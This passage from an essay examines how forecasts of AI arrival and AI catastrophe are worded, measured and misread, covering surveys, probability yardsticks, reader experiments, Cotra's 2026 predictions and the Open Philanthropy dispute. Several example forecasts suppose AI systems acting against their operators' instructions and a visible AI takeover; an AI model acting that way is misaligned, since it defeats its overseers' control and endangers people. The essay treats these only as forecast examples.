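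Nobody has shown why. Perhaps people asked for the chance of something unprecedented start near zero, while people asked for a year have to picture it happening and then guess how long it will take. Respondents who see fixed periods of 10, 20 and 50 years may also assume that 50 years is a sensible time for something so extreme to become probable, much as the "1 in X" scale encouraged very large values of X for extinction.

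The usual headline from the 2023 survey, a 50% chance by 2047, gives equal weight to two forms of the question. Answers from those asked for dates implied 2040, and answers from those asked for chances implied 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date since the 2022 survey, which gave 2060. That shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues combined the forms in the same way both times. But someone who compares a survey that asked for dates with one that asked for chances could easily find a shift of this size that has nothing to do with AI.

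### Different milestones under one name

A larger gap appears when the milestone changes slightly. The 2023 survey also asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with a forecast chance within 20 years of 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

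Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the occupation question drew later dates than the task question. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles. Some people may have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Only the task question asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A reporter could finish the sentence "AI researchers expect machines to match humans by" with 2047 or 2116, depending on which question they read.

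The June 2026 results from a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters need the same care. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The panel answered in April and May, and its question had several parts that a short summary would lose:

- AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
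- It had to be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.
- The event was that more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists.
- The dates assumed that this would happen before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

The condition that AGI arrives this century changes the answer most. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then its overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which becomes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between those dates, probably in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians of different answers don't multiply exactly, but by the experts' own numbers, the date is several years later than "experts expect AGI by 2050" implies.

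A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet the main definition years before it meets the footnote's. The reverse is also possible, because the footnote's definition has no cost limit.

People can also mistake a forecast of a panel's opinions for the probability of an event. An earlier round asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and their average answer was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute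 later corrected the wording of its report.

The same panelists gave much earlier dates for a narrower milestone, AI that can complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert expected it by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. A headline about "expert AI timelines" could refer to any of these dates.

In November 2026, the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures team's milestone requires at least as much ability as the panel's, which should make its date later, but the panel's tests of price and agreement should make the panel's date later. The panel also answered months before new estimates of how fast AI research was speeding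 up. Most of the remaining gap is probably real disagreement about AI.

"As soon as" marks the early end of a range but doesn't indicate the middle. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution gave about a 10% chance of AGI within a year, and "as soon as next year" would have described it fairly. By November, the phrase also fairly described the forecasts of colleagues of his who put the chance as high as 65%.

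Company leaders' statements often have the same gaps. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. If he meant the same system both times, the statements are consistent only if "most likely" meant that 2026-2027 was the most probable period, with perhaps a 40% chance, rather than that its probability was well above half. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more precise definition before judging Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. It put the chance at around 6% under that definition.

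*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by the endpoint of an AI timeline: an AI system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. These could be years apart, and someone might think the first is likely and the last unlikely.

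In the same post, Mowshowitz calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027. The British yardstick's ranges for these two phrases don't overlap, so no number fits both, and readers in Kucharski's quiz put them even further apart. Mowshowitz probably meant a chance well below half but too large to ignore. Readers still have to guess the number, even though he specifies the event and the year.

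## Writing a likelihood statement that readers take as meant

Suppose a writer thinks a certain kind of AI accident has about a 15% chance of happening by 2035 and wants readers to understand the estimate as roughly that figure. The writer has six main options.

| Form | Example | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | "very unlikely" | Easy to write; claims no more precision than the evidence supports | Readers supply their own numbers |
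| Phrase, with a yardstick elsewhere | "very unlikely", with a table in an appendix | Makes many writers consistent with one another | Many readers never look at the table |
| Phrase with its range beside it | "very unlikely (5–20%)" | Readers can't miss the definition | Readers may take the definition for the writer's own uncertainty |
| Number | "15%" | Anyone can compare it, use it in a calculation or score it | Looks more exact than it is |
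| Numerical range | "10–25%" | Shows how unsure the writer is | A scorer still needs one figure |
| Bet | $15 against $85 that it happens | Insincerity costs money | Shows only a limit on the writer's probability |

People who give probabilities tend to prefer words to numbers. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, point out that words let a speaker express doubt without losing face. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an accident needs to know the probability separately from any advice the wording implies.

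A bet shows that the writer means a likelihood statement, but it sets only a minimum on the probability they believe. Someone who stakes $15 to win $85 if the accident happens must think its chance is at least 15%, but might think it is 60%. Bets on catastrophe are also hard to settle, because the winner may be dead. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first and for the worried person to repay more later if the catastrophe hasn't happened. If the chance of catastrophe over nine years is 10%, a fair repayment on $100 is $111 before interest. Interest at 4% would by itself bring the repayment to $142, so the agreed sum depends more on interest rates than on anyone's view of AI.

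### Three official yardsticks

Organisations whose staff write many forecasts often adopt a yardstick. The US intelligence agencies use the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that analysts usually call ICD 203. The British one appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The IPCC's current scale comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

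| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
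| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, "a realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist, so a writer who uses one of their scales needs to name it.

The British scale has gaps, such as the one between 5% and 10%. They matter little if analysts round to the nearest five points, as the approximate signs in the official table suggest they do. Even then, no phrase covers 50%, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of it and "likely" starts at about 55%.

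The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". This is logical if "likely" means "at least 66%", as Mastrandrea and colleagues intend. But readers normally assume that a writer who thought something very likely would have said so, and they take "likely" to exclude "very likely". An earlier table, in the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, fits that reading better because it puts "likely" at 66–90% and "very likely" at 90–99%. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that critics also found the 2010 framework inconsistently applied.

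All three scales are too coarse at low probabilities for statements about AI catastrophe. The American scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, while "remote chance" and "exceptionally unlikely" each cover everything from their upper limits down to one in a billion.

The yardsticks also separate likelihood from confidence, which is the quality of the evidence behind an estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", so a news report could easily turn "very low confidence" in a finding about AI risk into "very low risk". An AI company that rates risks "very low" needs to say whether it means likelihood or confidence.

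Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If Kent's colleagues had done this in 1951, they would have discovered their disagreement before publication.

### Where the reader sees the range

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers use a yardstick. They gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. Each person saw the sentences in one of four formats and gave the lowest and highest probabilities the writers might have meant, along with a best estimate.

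To measure agreement, Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges overlap by 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the agreement is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the official range |
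|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| Range pops up when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The link did little because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those who had it opened the table, on average for two of the eight sentences. Among those who did, the overlap was still just 44%. Even when the range was printed beside the phrase, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside it.

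The overlap figures somewhat understate how well readers understood the terms. If someone takes "likely" to mean 60–70%, their range is entirely inside the official 55–80%, but it scores an overlap of 40% because it is narrower. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it ranks the formats in the same order.

David Budescu and colleagues had earlier found the same advantage with sentences from IPCC reports. By Wintle and colleagues' account, 40% of readings were consistent with the IPCC's ranges when readers saw the ranges in brackets, against 27% when readers had a link to the table, which they opened about one time in eight. The advantage held in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. In both formats, agreement was much lower than with the US yardstick, perhaps partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap.

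These experiments left open whether the phrase adds anything once the numbers are there. A 2021 study tested NATO's yardstick, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" 60–90%, on about 1,200 Canadians and Americans. All of them saw the yardstick, some without its numbers. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. One group read a phrase, another the phrase with its range, and a third the range alone.

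The range alone produced as much agreement as the phrase and range together on all of the study's three measures. The phrase alone did badly. Although its readers had just seen the yardstick, their median answers for "unlikely" and "likely" were both about 50%. About 11% of these readers gave 50% as their best estimate with hardly any range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. They may not have connected the words with numbers.

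Most people can presumably tell "unlikely" from "likely", so some of the answers were probably careless. About a fifth of the participants gave a best estimate that was below their own lowest value or above their own highest. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, recruited people through the same survey company and got an average of 48% for "unlikely", more than twice the average in Adam Kucharski's quiz. But news readers may be as inattentive as people in a paid survey, and numbers helped these participants a good deal.

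A number alone is preferable to a phrase followed by a number in brackets. When Knapp, Gardner and Woolf told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment, "common (up to 1 in 10)" led them to overestimate the risk far more than "up to 1 in 10". The bracketed range is also ambiguous, because a writer who is sure the chance is 15% and one who thinks it could be anything from 5% to 20% would both write "very unlikely (5–20%)".

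The review *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025) concludes that combining words and numbers may work best. A writer who wants to use a probability phrase can avoid ambiguity by putting the estimate next to it, as in "very unlikely (about 15%)".

### The case against numbers

The British government expresses likelihood in words rather than numbers so that readers won't think its judgements are more precise than they are, since most of those judgements don't rest on quantitative data. A reader who sees "15%" may think somebody calculated it.

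Numbers can also make a forecaster seem less credible. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, Collins and Mandel described a financial adviser who used either words or roughly equivalent numbers to forecast whether a stock would rise substantially. Participants then learned what had happened and rated the adviser.

| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | Adviser with more credibility |
|---|---|---|
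| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | Rose | The one who gave a number |
| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" |
| "Likely", or a 70–75% chance | Rose or fell | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 25% chance" doesn't clearly recommend anything. Clear advice gets more credit when it turns out well and more blame when it doesn't.

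This gives people who warn of improbable disasters a reason to avoid numbers, because those disasters usually don't happen. In the larger experiment, words had an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations when the stock fell, and numbers had one of 0.80 when it rose. If a 25% forecast of a rise is well calibrated, the stock falls three times in four, so words have an advantage of about 0.15 on average. For a 1% risk, words would have the advantage nearly every time, if the effects were the same size. After a decade without an AI catastrophe, someone who had called one "unlikely" would probably look wiser than someone who had given it a 10% chance, even if both had meant the same thing.

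A more basic objection is that some numbers have nothing behind them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this is true of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They see three ways in which a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic:

- Past cases. Car insurers have records of similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, none of which shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
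- A theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable model.
- Judgement. Without cases or a theory, the forecaster is guessing, and the guesses differ enormously. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more.

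Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether that forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows and states the true probability of every event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion to have the same chance of getting the better Brier score.

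They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A group's bias would normally show up in its results, but here there are no results to check.

This matters because governments might act on the numbers. Multiplied by billions of lives, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government has to be able to justify such measures to the people they burden, and that an unexplained guess can't do that. Numbers also don't guarantee that people understand each other. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would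 associate with that label. They would prefer a blunt statement of concern without a probability.

### Replies to these objections

A writer can deal with false precision by rounding, writing "about", or giving a range. Analysts can also get used to giving numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" after its probability phrases from 2004 to 2011. The staff resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like scientific measurements, but they adapted, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgements in their reports. According to an article published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency ran an earlier trial, adding percentages to two of its main report series starting in January 1976. The trial didn't change the general practice, and ICD 203 still requires the standard phrases.

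Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to words as much as to numbers. If nobody has grounds for "3%", nobody has grounds for "unlikely" either, and a government that does nothing is also relying on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", which is a likelihood claim about extinction. A commenter asked how they could know this if the risk can't be estimated.

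Their point about track records is sound, but their figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either score. If all the questions concern events with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 are enough, which a forecasting site could collect. A good result would show skill with small probabilities in general, but not that the skill extends to AI extinction.

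*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to the essay, defends probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this for AI milestones, such as performance on realistic tasks or effects on the economy. The dispute is therefore mainly about extinction, which nobody will ever have a track record of predicting.

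For extinction, a numerical range conveys uncertainty better than a word does. A minister who reads "Estimates by people who have studied the question run from below 0.1% to above 10%" can see that the figure is unreliable, which "a low risk" would hide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why a probability isn't enough by itself, since decision-makers also need to know how good the evidence is and how widely reasonable opinions differ. The writer can add both in the sentence after the range.

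### What rounding loses

Later research suggests that the evidence behind estimates can often support a scale of eleven phrases, although Kent doubted this for most estimates. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which people forecasting events of the kind intelligence agencies cover could reliably distinguish between nine and twelve levels of probability. People asked to express probabilities in words usually come up with only five or six. A seven-step yardstick therefore loses some of the distinctions that good forecasters can make, but adding more phrases wouldn't help much if readers couldn't tell them apart.

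Stating q when you believe p raises your Brier score by (q − p)² on average. Suppose perfectly informed forecasters replace each probability with the middle of its range in the US yardstick. If the probabilities are spread evenly, this adds about 0.003 to the average score of 0.167 they would get by stating exact probabilities, making their scores only 2% worse.

Scores understate the harm of misreading very low probabilities, though. If a writer believes the risk is 0.1% and a reader takes "almost no chance" to mean 3%, the misreading worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.001. But a reader who budgets in proportion to the risk will spend thirty times as much as the writer's estimate warrants. For statements about catastrophe, this is a better argument for precision than the loss in score.

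### Rewriting a vague sentence

The sentence "There is a real possibility that AI will cause a catastrophe" can't be scored. A writer can repair it in six steps. The numbers here are only illustrations.

1. Name the event. "AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will cause at least 10,000 deaths in a single disaster." This leaves out terrorists who use AI, so a writer who worries about them needs a second forecast.
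2. Give the period. "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035."
3. State the condition. "Whether or not governments slow AI development." Without this, some readers will assume that development continues at full speed.
4. Replace "a real possibility" with a number, such as 3%. Since people answer very differently on percentage and "1 in X" scales, giving both ("3%, or about 1 in 33") helps readers to check that they have understood. Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend giving the opposite figure, here a 97% chance that it won't happen.
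5. Say how to decide the outcome. "The event counts if a national government's official inquiry makes that finding by the end of 2037." Some real disasters would never get such an inquiry, so the writer may have to lower the number slightly.
6. Say what the number rests on and how far other people disagree.

The result is longer but still readable:

> There is about a 3% chance (1 in 33) that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will cause at least 10,000 deaths in a single disaster, whether or not governments slow AI development. The event counts if a national government's official inquiry makes that finding by the end of 2037. This estimate is a judgement based on recent incidents, and other people who have studied them give figures from 0.1% to 20%.

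The threshold of 10,000 deaths is high enough to count as a catastrophe and low enough that people would survive to investigate it. A writer who means extinction should say so, but nobody would be left to score that forecast if it came true.

Even the improved sentence won't show much about the writer's skill, because forecasts of 3% and 0.1% get almost the same score if the event doesn't happen. The writer can also forecast a more probable event based on the same reasoning, such as a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 an official inquiry will find that an AI system acting against instructions caused at least one death. If such events are much rarer than forecast, that is evidence against the 3% as well.

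### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

Careful wording reduces disputes about what a forecast meant, but some doubt usually remains. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She set the deadline at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December and put the odds at about 80% for five tasks and 20% for five harder ones. In August, nearly five months before the deadline, she reviewed them in another Planned Obsolescence post (2026).

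| Field | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
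| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad prediction was easy to judge, because several AI systems got full marks in July. The party prediction was harder, because Cotra had predicted an ability, and an AI can have an ability that nobody has demonstrated. She asked two AI models to help score it. Anthropic's Fable judged that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone reporting it, and OpenAI's Sol judged that the task was probably still undone. Cotra leaned towards Sol but settled on "unclear", because AI might manage the job with more setup and expense than a party is worth.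 Her January post had limited the AI's budget to about what a person would charge, but it had no rule about setup. "Someone will publish a full record of an AI organising such a party" would have been easier to judge.

The verb "write" made it unclear whether Cotra's mathematics prediction had been beaten. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first counted the prediction as beaten. Other people then pointed out that she had said "write a paper", and doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to do that by itself. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she called the prediction beaten "in spirit". The Brier score for a 20% forecast is 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't, so the score changes a lot depending on whether the prediction is judged by its spirit or its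 exact wording.

Some wording also changed between the two posts. In the January post, AI had to match "a top player" at Slay the Spire 2. The version quoted in August adds "who's been playing for 50 hours", which makes the test easier to pass. Anyone who wants to score a forecast later should save a dated copy of it.

Cotra's use of "falsified" could also mislead a quick reader. She calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has achieved the task, which makes sense for the harder tasks because she expected AI to fail them. But she also uses the word for the Pokémon task, which she had given AI an 80% chance of achieving, so that "falsified" prediction came true.

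The same January post gives numerical forecasts, which were easier to check. Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time would be those that take a human expert 24 hours. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

But numbers can be ambiguous too. She had forecast that AI companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion in 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. She had started from a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion supplied by the survey's organisers, but a friend who looked into it put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. The same growth rate from there would have given $24 billion, a much smaller miss. A numerical question therefore needs an agreed source for its starting value as well as its outcome.

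## Deciding what an old, vague forecast said

When Cotra's prediction about writing a paper proved ambiguous, she could say what she had meant because she had made it only seven months earlier. People judging forecasts from the 2010s seldom have that help. The forecasters may have changed their minds, and people who quote them may be trying to win an argument. A judge therefore has to decide what a forecast meant before scoring it, and can do so in six steps.

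| Step | What the judge writes down | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover the exact words and context | The full sentence, any definition or number near it, and whether the author was joking | The judge trusts a summary or somebody's memory |
| 2. Settle who spoke, and for whom | A named person or group, and whether the words give a belief, a model's output or other people's opinions | One employee's report becomes "what the organisation believed" |
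| 3. Fix the event as then defined | The definition the author was using at the time | A newer or better-known milestone takes its place |
| 4. Fix the dates | The day the author made the forecast and the day it runs out | The deadline drifts, or nobody agrees which day counts as the start |
| 5. Get a band from readers who don't know the outcome | The range those readers give the phrase | Readers who know what happened adjust their numbers to fit |
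| 6. Write the rules down first and apply them to rivals too | The choices made in the other steps, before anyone calculates a score | The judge reads friends generously and opponents literally |

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. In December 2025 he published a post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, inviting people to refute a claim he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy had overestimated the time until AGI and underestimated the probability of ruin by AI, and that it had allocated its money based on these views. He made the same complaint about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially about its members in Oxford.

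Yudkowsky's main examples were two reports by people then on Open Philanthropy's staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of about 30 years until transformative AI. Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of ruin had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had publicly backed such views.

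He deserves credit for saying in advance what would count against him, but he worded the test in two ways. In the middle of the post, he attacks a median of more than 30 years and a chance of ruin below 10%. Towards the end, the targets are "30 years or longer" and "10% or lower". Cotra's median was almost exactly 30 years, and Toby Ord, a leading Oxford member of the movement, had published a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. Whether their views count as targets depends on which wording a judge picks, so the judge has to pick before looking at the evidence.

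### The words and their surroundings

People in the dispute often relied on memory. Yudkowsky wrote that a funder could pay superforecasters and get a forecast of a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* assumed that he meant the 2022 forecasting tournament and looked up its report. The superforecasters' 5th percentile for the gold medal was 2025, so they had given it at least a 5% chance of happening by then. The commenter asked Yudkowsky for his source.

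People can also quote a phrase without its definition. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, wrote that there was a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within 20 years. Readers who see only that phrase might guess 2% or 30%. Karnofsky immediately explained that he put the probability at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust, and that he was highly confident a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more.

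In the same post, Karnofsky also saw a "serious possibility", with no number attached, that progress in AI could bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sherman Kent's colleagues had read that phrase as anything from 20% to 80%. Three years after the post, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser described the 2016 estimate as "a reasonable chance" and put the 10% in a footnote. A judge who found the three phrases in separate documents might record three forecasts of different strength, although "nontrivial" and "reasonable" refer to the same number.

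Yudkowsky expected people to cite the 10%, and he didn't accept it as a defence. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While somebody else shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, the man announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. Yudkowsky objected to the statement's effect on other people, but a judge still has to record what Karnofsky said as a forecast of at least 10% within 20 years.

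That forecast also can't settle the argument about medians, because someone with a median of 2030 and someone with a median of 2060 could both truthfully say "at least 10% by 2036".

### Whose belief it was

An organisation has no timeline of its own. Its staff hold private beliefs, some of them publish reports, and its managers decide what to fund. The estimates that people cited in the dispute come from different people and concern different events:

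| Estimate | Event | Chance by 2036 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's post, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% | Not given |
| Eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 (private) | AGI | At least 50%, for six of the eight | 2034 |
| Cotra's report, 2020 | Transformative AI | Over 10% | 2050 to 2055 |
| Open Philanthropy report on prior probabilities, 2021 | AGI | 8% | After 2100 |
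| Karnofsky's post, November 2021 | Transformative AI | At least 10% | 2060 |

The 2021 report on priors was designed to use almost no information about AI except how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses its figures as a starting point, to be adjusted using better evidence. Someone looking for the longest timeline Open Philanthropy ever published could still cite the report's figures as the organisation's belief.

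Even the median for Cotra's report depends on whether the source gives her own belief or her model's output. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave 2050 as Cotra's own median, while Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, summarised the report as giving about a 50% chance by 2055.

Karnofsky replied that his November 2021 post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was the best public account of his views at the time and for several years before. In it he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, which was 39 years away. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the published timeline of the person in charge of the AI grants. An AI safety researcher whose former laboratory had received money from Open Philanthropy agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% chance of ruin were a reasonable summary of the organisation's views around 2020, though it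 left out a great deal of detail.

The charge against Oxford is weaker. In 2017 Ord asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the university, to draw curves showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each date. They drew them without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, was only 17 years away, and it stays the same if any one person is left out.

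Whether this refutes Yudkowsky depends on whom he meant by "Oxford EA". When asked, he gave the philosopher William MacAskill as an example. MacAskill replied that his views on timelines had been wrong, and that people shouldn't treat him as representative of the others. So the charge may fit MacAskill, but it doesn't fit Ord's group. A judge would need a list of names before scoring the claim.

Ord's evidence is also limited because the curves stayed private for eight years, and he released the dates to answer an accusation that they contradict. Someone whose old curve peaked in 2090 would have had less reason to look for it. The curves are still much better evidence than memories. MacAskill recalled that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years, but the curve gave 17. The difference is small, and MacAskill may have been rounding, but nobody could have checked his figure without the curve.

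Private beliefs may have differed from published ones for other reasons. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so in public, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to join rather than dangerous. Another commenter wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

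### What the funding shows

Yudkowsky asked about decisions as well as beliefs, and his critics' strongest reply was about decisions. One commenter thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and more risk than "30 years" and "10%". Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he would not have given AI such high priority without his 10% estimate. In 2025 he added that he had spent a lot of time on what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

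A funder can do this while believing that AGI is probably far off. Suppose it thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that a grant does five times as much good if it does. If a grant does 1 unit of good in the slower case, short timelines contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the expected benefit and longer ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The funder should then plan mainly for short timelines, even though it thinks they are unlikely, so a judge can't infer a funder's median forecast from its grants.

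Yudkowsky still argued that money given as a precaution, on the theory that AI is probably many years away and probably won't kill everyone, tends to fund papers that do more harm than good. The commenter then reasonably asked whether the facts Yudkowsky had requested mattered to his claim at all. Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone with shorter timelines controlled the money. Whether the grants did good is also worth asking, but answering one question doesn't settle the other.

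### What "transformative AI" meant

Yudkowsky described Cotra's median as a timeline to AGI. She had forecast something else, and Open Philanthropy's own definition of it changed from one document to the next:

| Source | What counts as transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016, rough version | AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution |
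| Karnofsky, 2016, detailed version | Any of these: AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI that can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or over half of all wages, at a similar cost; or AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or weapons, that itself drives the transition |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software that would raise the growth of the world economy about tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable |
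| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology |

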